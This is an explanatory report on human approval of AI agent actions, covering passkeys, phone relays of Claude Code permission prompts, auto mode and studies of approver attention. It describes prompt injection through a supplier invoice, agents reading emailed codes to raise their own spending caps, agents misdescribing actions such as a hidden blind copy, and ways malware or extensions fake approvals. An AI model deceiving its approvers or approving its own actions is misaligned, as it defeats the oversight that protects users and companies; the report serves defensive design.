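# Approving AI agent actions on separate hardware: passkeys, push approval and trusted displays

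## What an approval has to prove, and against which attacks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, running commands, changing records or paying bills, and carries them out through software tools. Many agent products ask a person for permission before taking a risky action, because models make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some approval of this kind.

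People usually see and answer an agent's approval request on the same computer that the agent is using. Approval on separate hardware moves part of that exchange to a phone, a security key (a small device that holds cryptographic keys and signs when its owner touches it) or a hardware wallet (a similar device with its own screen, made for cryptocurrency). The underlying problem is older than agents. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that banks and wallet makers already use separate screens so that customers can see what they are signing.

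### A payment of 4,800 euros

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent reads a supplier's invoice in the inbox and asks to pay 4,800 euros to the account number printed at the bottom.

The model first writes a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool ("make payment") and its parameters (payee, account number, amount and reference). The agent client, the program the agent runs in, receives the call and pauses because payments need permission. The approver, here the company's finance manager, sees a prompt and answers yes or no. Finally, the enforcement point, the component that carries out or releases the action, checks for a valid approval and then pays. It could be the bank itself or a gateway that is the only holder of the company's banking credentials.

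In many products the agent client writes the approval prompt, records the user's answer and executes the call, so whoever controls the client can skip the check. An enforcement point is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one that checks every tool call against a written policy before the call runs, taking a median of 53 milliseconds. In an adversarial test with a $5,000 bounty, social engineering worked on the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. But such a policy can only apply rules that someone wrote beforehand, such as a payment limit. The finance manager still has to be asked whether the company really owes this supplier 4,800 euros, because the policy cannot determine that.

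When the manager's yes arrives, the enforcement point has five things to establish:

- Who approved: the manager, or anyone with access to the manager's account?
- What exactly: 4,800 euros to this account number, or "a payment", or whatever the agent does this afternoon?
- On which display did the manager read it, and who else could change the text there?
- When: has the approval expired, and has it already released a payment?
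- Who checks all this: the enforcement point itself, or the agent client on its behalf?

A login establishes only who the user is. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, writes that every login prompt so far was meant to answer one question, "are you who you say you are?", and that agents break the assumption behind it because the person is no longer the one at the keyboard. Under the stricter test set by Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if an attacker can't produce the approval just by taking over the agent, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

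### Seven attacks

Prompt injection is the reason to assume a hostile agent. Text planted in material the agent reads, such as an invoice, can make it follow an attacker's instructions. Language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The NCSC expects the problem to remain "a residual risk" that no product will remove entirely, according to the news site The Record. Attackers also have other methods, and seven attacks on the payment matter.

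| Attack | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| Misleading description | An injected agent asks to pay the attacker's account and describes this as the usual supplier invoice. |
| Self-answered prompt | Software on the agent's machine clicks "approve" or enters the code. |
| Stolen session | The attacker phishes the manager's login, or copies a session that is already open, and approves from elsewhere. |
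| Reuse or substitution | An old approval releases a second payment, or the account number changes after the manager says yes. |
| Falsified display | The manager's screen shows the right account while the device signs for another. |
| Compromised approval device or service | The attacker controls the manager's phone, or the server that relays or verifies approvals. |
| Inattentive approver | Every component works, and the manager approves without reading. |

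An agent can answer its own approval prompt without an attacker's involvement. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave agents a wallet protected by emailed codes. Most of the models they tested read the code from the owner's inbox and raised their own spending cap at least once.

An attacker can steal a session during login or after it. A fake login page can pass a hand-typed code straight on to the real service, so NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US government's rules for logins, does not count such codes as phishing-resistant. A passkey resists the fake page because it works only for the real site's domain name. But NIST also warns that an attacker who takes over the session after a legitimate login can do similar damage. A strong login in the morning therefore does little to show that the manager approved the 4,800-euro payment, so the manager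 has to approve that payment separately.

Designers most often rule out a compromised approval device by assumption. Kodathala and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the phone and the gateway are uncompromised. A less noticeable attack is to leave the manager's device alone and register another one in the manager's name. NIST calls this unauthorized binding and recommends registering devices in person or over an authenticated, encrypted connection.

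Attackers can also exploit an approver's inattention. NIST no longer accepts a once common method in which the user compares a code on two screens and taps "approve". Attackers sent repeated requests until somebody tapped to make them stop. Limiting the number of requests helps only partly. With limits in place, flooding still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against a simulated approver built by Kodathala and colleagues. They assumed its attention span, so the figure is weak evidence of how real finance managers would respond.

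### What a signature covers

Most of the defences rest on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. With an approved function, according to NIST's *Glossary*, nobody can feasibly work back from the output to an input, or find two different inputs with the same output. An action digest is the hash of the payment's payee, account, amount and every other parameter, written in a fixed format together with a one-time number and an expiry time. If the amount changes from 4,800 to 4,801, the digest no longer matches.

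The fixed format matters because two programs that write the same number differently will compute different digests for the same payment. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in a Microsoft toolkit for governing agents, where three of five sample decimal numbers would hash differently in a verifier written in another programming language. The mismatch there blocks a legitimate approval, which is better than allowing an unauthorized action.

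The other component is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but not create one. If the manager's device signs the action digest, the bank can verify that this device approved this payment, and an auditor can verify it again a year later. NIST notes that a signature alone does not prevent replay, because a copy is as valid as the original. This is why the one-time number is needed, and why the enforcement point has to remember which numbers it has accepted.

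Binding the approval to the action in this way is the dependable part of the process. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a passkey approval that covered a session but no particular action failed every time against replay, changed parameters, and attempts to extend a standing permission to a new recipient. An approval bound to the full digest stopped all three attacks. Existing software often lacks this binding. The same researchers audited ten toolkits for building agents and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. The binding held in three and partly held in one. In the other four, someone could change the action after it was approved.

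WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, uses key pairs for ordinary logins. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) calls the service that requests proof the relying party, and whatever holds the private key and signs the authenticator. The authenticator may be a security key, a secure chip in a phone or plain software. At registration, it creates a key pair for that relying party alone and sends it the public key. Later, the relying party sends a fresh challenge, the user makes a gesture, and the authenticator returns a signed reply. If the relying party derives the challenge from an action digest, the same procedure approves one payment.

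The gesture can establish user presence, which means that someone touched the authenticator. It can also establish user verification, which means that a PIN or biometric also matched, so that person was probably the owner. Either one hinders malware, which cannot press a physical button. Neither establishes user consent as W3C defines it, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The authenticator signs the challenge without showing it, and if it has no screen, the standard leaves the prompts to the browser and the computer. In the payment example, that computer may be the laptop on which the agent runs.

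A trusted display closes this gap. It is a screen whose content the computer or operating system under attack cannot change, such as the screen of a hardware wallet. Breckenridge and colleagues explain why a trustworthy button is not enough without a trusted display. A button press shows that the person agreed, but not what they agreed to, so malware that controls the screen can show a harmless payment while the device signs a different one.

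Without further evidence, the bank still cannot tell whether a key is inside the manager's security key or the agent generated it a minute ago. Attestation provides that evidence in a signed statement, traceable to a manufacturer or platform, about the hardware, key or app that is replying. It can also show whether the key can leave the device. Synced passkeys can, because they are designed to be copied between their owner's devices. Breckenridge and colleagues argue that this matters even without theft, because a manager tired of prompts might hand an extractable key to the agent and later blame the agent for the payments. If attestation shows that the key is locked in hardware, the manager cannot hand it over, though they can still approve payments carelessly.

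### Device, display and source of the description

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no software on the agent's own machine can replace separate hardware if the agent has taken over the machine. In their model, everything between a person and a remote service passes through a machine the agent controls. The machine has access to everything the person sees, and the person starts with no secret, so the machine can work out what the person would send to approve an action. If the procedure always lets a genuine approval through, the machine can send the same message while the person declines, and the service cannot distinguish the two cases. A memorised password would help only until the person first types it, because the machine can then read it.

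A trusted device is necessary but not sufficient. It needs a secure link to the person, meaning that it must either show something the machine cannot read or accept something the machine cannot forge. It also needs the same kind of link to the service, which in practice means attestation. On this analysis, a plain security key is not enough because it has no display, nor are common push-approval apps, because the service gets no attestation of their keys.

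A second channel is a path for showing an action and returning the decision that the agent client can neither read, alter nor answer. Products that claim to offer one may be independent of the agent in three separate respects:

- Device: the approval comes from hardware that the agent's computer cannot operate.
- Display: the approver reads the action on a screen that the agent's computer cannot change.
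- Source of the description: a component outside the agent builds the text on that screen from the actual tool call.

A channel can have one without the others.

| Channel | Device | Display | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" typed into the agent's chat | No | No | No |
| Security key touched at the agent's laptop | Yes | No | Only if the bank or a gateway supplies the text |
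| Phone prompt with text written by the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt on the agent's computer, built from the call by a separate program | No | No | Yes |
| Phone prompt built from the call by an outside gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A phone prompt that shows the agent's own text is deceptive because it looks like two-factor security. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models as approvers, a job that some agent products already give to a model. In one test, the user had asked for a report to go to the boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read a card built from the actual call. Over a larger set of attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card. The card also made them refuse 16% of harmless requests,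 mostly because the test messages contained dummy text. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%.

Simulated approvers gave a similar result on a standard set of injection attacks. When the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% of attacks got past an approver that read the agent's text, and 3% got past one that compared the card with the task. But the card still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and an approver programmed to believe the explanation let 54% through again. Removing the box reduced this to 5%.

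In the same experiments, the separate device added almost no protection. A prompt built from the call but shown on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for reasons unrelated to the device. The researchers report this as a negative result, but it follows from the set-up, in which they compromised the agent and never the screen. The case for the phone therefore rests on the signature it leaves for an auditor and on attacks where the attacker fully controls the computer and can answer prompts itself or falsify the display. Protection against a misleading description depends on who writes the text.

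An accurate approval text is easy to write for a payment, because the payee, account and amount fully describe it. It is much harder to write for a shell command, whose effect may depend on a script it calls or code it downloads. Weng built a program that describes commands without relying on the agent and flags whatever it cannot interpret. In tests, it gave no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 known ways of abusing ordinary Unix tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, and each of these would have required another prompt for the approver.

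## Claude Code's permission prompts and their relay to a phone

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It runs in a terminal or code editor on the user's computer, where it edits files and runs shell commands. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before most of these actions. Anthropic also lets users answer these prompts from a phone, and it has published figures on how carefully people read them.

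### The prompt in the terminal

When the agent wants to run a project's tests, Claude Code pauses and shows a dialog in the terminal. In Anthropic's documentation example, the dialog contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve once, approve all later commands that begin with `npm test`, switch to automated review, or refuse. If the user chooses to approve all later `npm test` commands, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project and applies it in every future session in that project.

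Claude Code, not the language model, enforces these rules, so the prompt still appears if the model doesn't follow its instructions. But the same program also displays the prompt, reads the answer and runs the command. Any software that controls the terminal could answer in the user's place. Anthropic treats this as a realistic risk. Its *Permission modes* lists the agent sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface among the actions that the automated reviewer blocks by default.

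The command in the permission dialog is the actual tool call, but the model normally writes the description of a shell command, according to Anthropic's *Channels reference*. A user who reads only the description is therefore relying on the agent's own account of what the command does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the action that runs.

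### Relaying the prompt to Telegram, Discord or iMessage

An agent that waits for permission does nothing until somebody returns to the keyboard. Anthropic's remedy, still a research preview, is to copy the prompt to a chat app. A small program called a channel server connects the Claude Code session to the chat service. It runs on the same machine as the agent, where Claude Code starts it as a subprocess. A request then takes this route:

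1. Claude Code opens the usual dialog in the terminal and passes a copy of the request to the channel server, with a random five-letter identifier.
2. The channel server composes a message and sends it to the user's chat app.
3. The user replies "yes" or "no", followed by the identifier.
4. The channel server checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts and passes the verdict to Claude Code, which applies it if the identifier matches an open request.

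The terminal dialog stays open while the phone prompt awaits an answer. Anthropic states that Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other prompt.

The identifiers are drawn from an alphabet of 25 letters, which gives almost 9.8 million combinations. If one repeats within a session, Claude Code ignores any chat reply that carries it, so a late "yes" can't approve a different command. To join the list for Telegram or Discord, a user messages the bot, receives a pairing code and approves it in the terminal session. The server should check the sender rather than the chat room, because otherwise anyone in a group chat could answer. Everyone on the list has full power to approve, and Anthropic advises adding only people the user trusts with it.

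Anthropic has also improved the text that Claude Code hands over. Earlier versions cut commands off after 200 characters. Newer versions pass on commands of up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer commands, they pass on the beginning and end, with a count of what is missing in between. They also neutralise invisible characters and characters that reverse the reading direction, and they mask passwords and keys that have recognisable formats.

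The channel server still controls how much of this reaches the phone. The sample server in the *Channels reference* sends only the tool's name and the description. For a shell command, the person on the phone would then see the model's own summary but not the command. The hidden blind copy in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues got past all 15 models in the same way.

### Why the phone is not an independent channel

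The phone is separate hardware, but everything it shows comes from the laptop, and its answer goes back there. Malware in control of the laptop could change the message before it leaves, or bypass the phone by answering in the terminal. Removing the terminal dialog would not fix this, because the phone's answer would still enter Claude Code through a program on the same laptop.

With the iMessage plugin, little of the exchange happens outside the agent's machine. According to Anthropic's plugin page, *iMessage*, it reads the Mac's local message database and sends replies through AppleScript, Apple's language for automating programs. Telegram messages pass through an outside company, but the token that lets a program act as the user's bot is in a file on the agent's machine.

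The relay fails two requirements for a second channel: the laptop can also give the approval, and a program on the laptop writes the description. The laptop can't redraw the phone's screen, but this helps little when the laptop supplies the words. The verdict consists of the identifier and "allow" or "deny". It has no signature or action digest, so a bank, a production server or a later auditor could not verify it.

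Permission prompts can also reach the phone through the Claude app. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes the app as "just a window into that local session". Messages travel through Anthropic's servers over an encrypted connection, so this route needs no chat bot or bot token, but the session on the laptop still produces the question and acts on the answer. GitHub's command-line coding agent has a similar feature, which GitHub's *About remote control* recommends for approving requests away from the desk so that a long task does not stall.

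Permission prompts and their relay to a phone are useful when the laptop has not been compromised but the model has misunderstood its task. A user on a train can then refuse a bad command as effectively as a user at the desk. However, the relay also allows commands to be approved from the user's Telegram account, so an attacker who takes over that account can approve them too.

### What 1,053 testers caught

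All of this assumes that the person reads the prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. It is more informative when compared with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work. Users evidently push back when they have something they can judge, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

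Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous could run.

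The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
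|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap, so part of the drop may be due to differences between the people who had long sessions and those who didn't.

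The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used the result to justify changing it. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, the gap would remain even after a large correction. If owners of real code caught dangerous commands at five times the testers' rate, they would catch 68%, which is still well short of 89%.

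The 89% also needs correcting, because it applies to commands that Anthropic chose for being clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Employees had refused some of these actions, so attentive people do catch such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

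### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, consider it a core vulnerability of human oversight.

Smaller studies of agent users are consistent with the experiment. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. It concludes that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust.

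Many Claude Code users have turned off some or most of the permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do, such as one for the routine-looking `python3 setup.py`.

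*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be replacing approval of each action with monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Interrupting works only if the user is watching, and it can come too late to stop a payment or a deletion.

### Why a second reviewer adds little

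Some organisations require two people to approve a risky action. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, both miss a command with probability 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75%, so the pair catches about 25%. At that individual rate, matching the automated check's 89% would take about 15 independent people. If each person has already answered 50 prompts and catches only 5%, the pair catches just under 10%.

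Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same prompt and lack the same information. Hossain and colleagues give an example similar to the invoice case. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look correct, so a second reviewer has no more reason to refuse than the first.

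Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but 24% when the screen quoted the user's original restriction and stated what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps. With a plain log containing the same facts, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the information rather than its arrangement. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference between the log and the better screen could be chance.

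Anthropic's own results also show overlap between the mistakes of people and software. People caught 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, or about 15%. Of the 116 that the check missed, they caught only 6, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Presumably some commands look harmless to both people and models.

Reviewers in one company also share deadlines and habits, and a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a command has a reason to check it less carefully. Two real people would therefore probably catch between 13.6% and 25%, with the lower figure applying if they always missed the same commands.

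### Saving confirmation for consequential actions

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the screen that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, a hundred careful decisions would take 55 minutes, and five would take less than three minutes.

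Confirmation on separate hardware takes even more effort, because the user has to pick up a phone or reach for a security key. If a company required it for every shell command, its engineers would soon touch the key as automatically as they now press Enter, and the signature would show only that someone had touched it. This is a reason to reserve hardware confirmation for a few actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. The company that pays invoices might require confirmation for a first payment to a new account number, but not for reading the inbox or drafting a reply. For recurring payments, the user might instead sign permission in advance.

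Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had built up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that in one case, fewer prompts accompanied worse decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third first wrote rules that said "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things.

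The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred the decision, and then mostly approved the actions when prompted. They had approved 133 of the 148 harmful or unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. People who ask to be consulted may therefore still approve actions they never requested. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result does not show that fewer prompts caused the worse decisions.

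The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment did far better than Anthropic's testers.

| Experiment | What each person judged | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts, during a coding task | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 actions, 7 of them beyond the task | About 60% |

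The percentages are not strictly comparable because the kinds of request differed. They likely also vary because bad requests were common in the two smaller studies, and judging requests was the participants' whole job. In ordinary coding, bad requests are rare and the prompt interrupts other work. Users might judge requests more carefully if a confirmation appeared only a few times a week, showed the actual action and required them to go to another device. None of these experiments tested that idea, since none included a physical gesture.

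An organisation can test whether its reviewers read the requests they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting requests that are materially wrong and blocking them before they take effect, whatever the reviewer answers. If reviewers approve them, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the company's policy states. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests responding to such misses with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining.

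### Automated review as the default

Anthropic responded to the fatigue by having Claude Code stop asking about most actions. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By late November, it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider, although users and administrators can choose another mode.

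In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. An agent hijacked by prompt injection therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text planted in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

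The evidence beyond the 1,053 testers is mixed in quality. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a prompt injection test by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% succeeded when the firm switched the safeguards off.

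Auto mode also reduces the number of prompts sent to the phone, since Claude Code has no dialog to relay when the classifier decides. The remaining prompts are the ones that merit a person's attention. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and *Permission modes* warns against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless it refers to a different kind of review, in which the reviewer sees few requests and knows that each one matters. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

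A user can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode. Claude Code shows that prompt in the same terminal as any other and accepts the answer there. The rule matches a command by its text and can miss the same program when the agent invokes it in another form, so Anthropic cautions that it is not a security boundary. For a production deployment or a payment, the service that carries out the action would have to require approval itself.

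## A passkey check before a tool call

A service can refuse to carry out an agent's action until it receives a signature from the user's passkey. Martin Besozzi, of the identity company TwoGenIdentity, built a prototype of such a check for Claude Code. *Securing AI Coding Agents with Real-Time Just-In-Time Authorization* presents an early version, in which an agent attempts a protected administrative action. Besozzi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agents Native Authorization via Structured Elicitation*, proposes a standard format for the messages involved. With a passkey, the check runs as follows:

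1. Claude Code sends the tool call to a gateway that stands in front of the administrative system.
2. The gateway consults a policy engine, learns that this action needs fresh approval, and holds the call.
3. The identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins, issues a WebAuthn challenge.
4. A hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs when a certain event occurs, hands the challenge to a local program. That program asks the user in the terminal to approve.
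5. The user touches the authenticator, and a device-bound passkey, whose private key never leaves its hardware, signs the challenge.
6. The identity provider verifies the signature and issues a token with the necessary privileges, and the gateway lets the call through.

The approval question still appears in the terminal, but typing "yes" there no longer releases the tool call. The gateway holds the call until it receives a token, which the identity provider issues only after it receives a valid signature.

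The published material is less clear about what the signature covers. *Securing AI Coding Agents* promises a signed record that ties the approval to the specific action, but in the draft standard the token shows only that a person passed an authentication challenge at a certain time. The parts of the draft on delivering the WebAuthn challenge and on security still read "TBD", and this version expired on 5 October 2026. What the service puts into the challenge determines whether a passkey signature approves one action or only confirms the user's identity.

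### The format of the signature

A WebAuthn signature covers some data that the authenticator writes and some that the browser writes. W3C calls these authenticator data and client data. If the company's gateway runs its approval page at `approve.example.com`, they contain the following for the 4,800-euro payment:

| Part | Field | Value for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticator data | Domain hash, 32 bytes | SHA-256 hash of `approve.example.com` |
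| Authenticator data | Flags, 1 byte | User presence and user verification |
| Authenticator data | Counter, 4 bytes | A higher number than last time |
| Client data | Type | `webauthn.get` |
| Client data | Challenge | The action digest |
| Client data | Origin | `https://approve.example.com` |

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. The browser sends the requesting domain to the authenticator, which rejects the request if it has no key for that domain. Each flag is a single bit. According to MDN's *Authenticator data*, a reference page for web developers, bit 0 records user presence, bit 2 records user verification, bit 3 records whether the key can be backed up, and bit 4 records whether a backup currently exists. A device-bound passkey can't be backed up, so after a successful fingerprint check the authenticator returns the flags byte 00000101.

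The counter helps detect copied keys. If a reply arrives with a number no higher than the last one, two devices may be using the same key. W3C treats this as a signal rather than proof, because replies can also arrive out of order. Authenticators without a counter always report zero.

The type distinguishes a request to use a key (`webauthn.get`) from a request to create one (`webauthn.create`). This prevents an attacker from passing off one kind of signature as the other. The standard has no separate type for approving a payment, so a payment and a login both carry `webauthn.get`.

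To spare small devices work, the browser hashes the client data and sends the authenticator only the 32-byte result. The authenticator appends this to its own 37 bytes and signs all 69:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means that one string of bytes follows the other. The authenticator never receives the challenge itself, so it could not display the payment even if it had a screen.

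### Signing the 4,800-euro payment

W3C requires relying parties to generate challenges at random, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. *Using WebAuthn for Signing*, from the security-key maker Yubico, describes replacing the random challenge with the hash of a file, which requires no changes to the user's browser or authenticator. A hash alone is enough for a document that someone signs once, but a payment also needs the one-time number, because otherwise this month's signature would also be valid for an identical payment next month.

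Thales, a French technology company, sells a version that includes such a number. In its example, a customer sends 423 euros to ACME inc., and the server computes:

challenge = SHA256(nonce | scheme | transaction-details)

The nonce is the one-time number, and the scheme identifies the calculation method. An authenticator handles the result like any other challenge, so Thales's extension works with every FIDO authenticator.

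The same idea applies to the invoice. Suppose the gateway alone holds the company's banking credentials.

1. The gateway copies the parameters from the tool call into a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order, no spaces between them and the amount written as text with two decimals. It adds 16 random bytes and an expiry time five minutes ahead:

```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","expires":"2026-12-07T10:05:00Z","nonce":"9f2c61d07be84a35b1e6c8024d7fa953","payee":"Example Supplies","reference":"INV-2071","tool":"make_payment"}
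```

2. It hashes this text with SHA-256. The 32-byte result is the action digest, which the gateway stores with the text and uses as the challenge.
3. The approval page shows the payee, account and amount, and asks for a passkey signature with user verification. The browser writes the digest into the client data as 43 characters.
4. The finance manager enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint, and the authenticator signs.
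5. The gateway checks the type, challenge, origin, domain hash and both flags, and verifies the signature with the manager's registered public key.
6. It recomputes the digest from the payment it is about to send. If this matches and the approval has not expired, it marks the one-time number as used and then pays. Marking the number first prevents two copies of the approval that arrive together from both succeeding.

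If someone changes the amount from 4,800 to 4,801 euros after the approval, the digest in step 6 no longer matches and the gateway rejects the call. An attacker could replace the challenge in the client data with the digest for 4,801 euros, but that changes the hash of the client data, so the signature check fails. The attacker would need a new signature, which requires another gesture from the manager.

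A gateway could instead keep the challenge random and record which payment it belongs to. This stops the same attacks as long as the record is intact, but it leaves weaker evidence. An auditor would see that the manager signed a random number and would have to trust the gateway's database for everything else. If the challenge is the digest, the auditor can recompute it from the stored text. Yubico advises archiving the client data and authenticator data with the signature, because nobody can verify the signature without them.

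### Attacks on the passkey and around it

The signature stops several of the seven attacks on the payment. Someone who steals the manager's session can open the approval page but cannot sign, and software on the laptop cannot supply the physical touch that signing requires. The gateway rejects a signature that has already been used or that was made for a different payment.

A passkey check also makes phishing much harder. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys and carried out two of their own, but found no way to exploit the passkey protocol remotely without first compromising the victim's system.

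The attacks they rated as easy bypass the passkey. A fake page can report that passkeys are unavailable and ask for the password instead. An attacker who obtains the password may be able to log in and register another passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password. An approval page should therefore offer no password or emailed code as a fallback, and it should require an existing passkey before accepting a new one. The second rule is inconvenient for a manager who has lost their only device, so the company needs a recovery procedure that an attacker cannot exploit.

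Prompt injection can still make the agent request a payment to the attacker's account. The gateway writes the approval page from the tool call, so the page shows the wrong account number, but a manager who approves the payment without noticing it will still produce a valid signature.

### What the manager sees

A signature doesn't show that the page displayed the payment whose digest the manager's key signed. When a browser on the agent's laptop draws the page, malware there can exploit this as follows:

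1. The malware requests a payment to the attacker's account, and the gateway issues a digest for it.
2. The manager opens the approval page for the genuine supplier.
3. The malware leaves the supplier's details on the screen but gives the authenticator the digest of the attacker's payment.
4. The manager touches the key, and every check at the gateway succeeds.

A browser extension may be enough to do this. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) points out that the standards assume the browser, including its extensions, is trustworthy. The researchers built a malicious extension and demonstrated attacks on ten popular web services. Of the 211,026 extensions they examined, 105,381 had enough permissions to do the same, although they found no sign that any did. According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), an attacker can also inject code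 that replaces the browser function a page uses to request a passkey.

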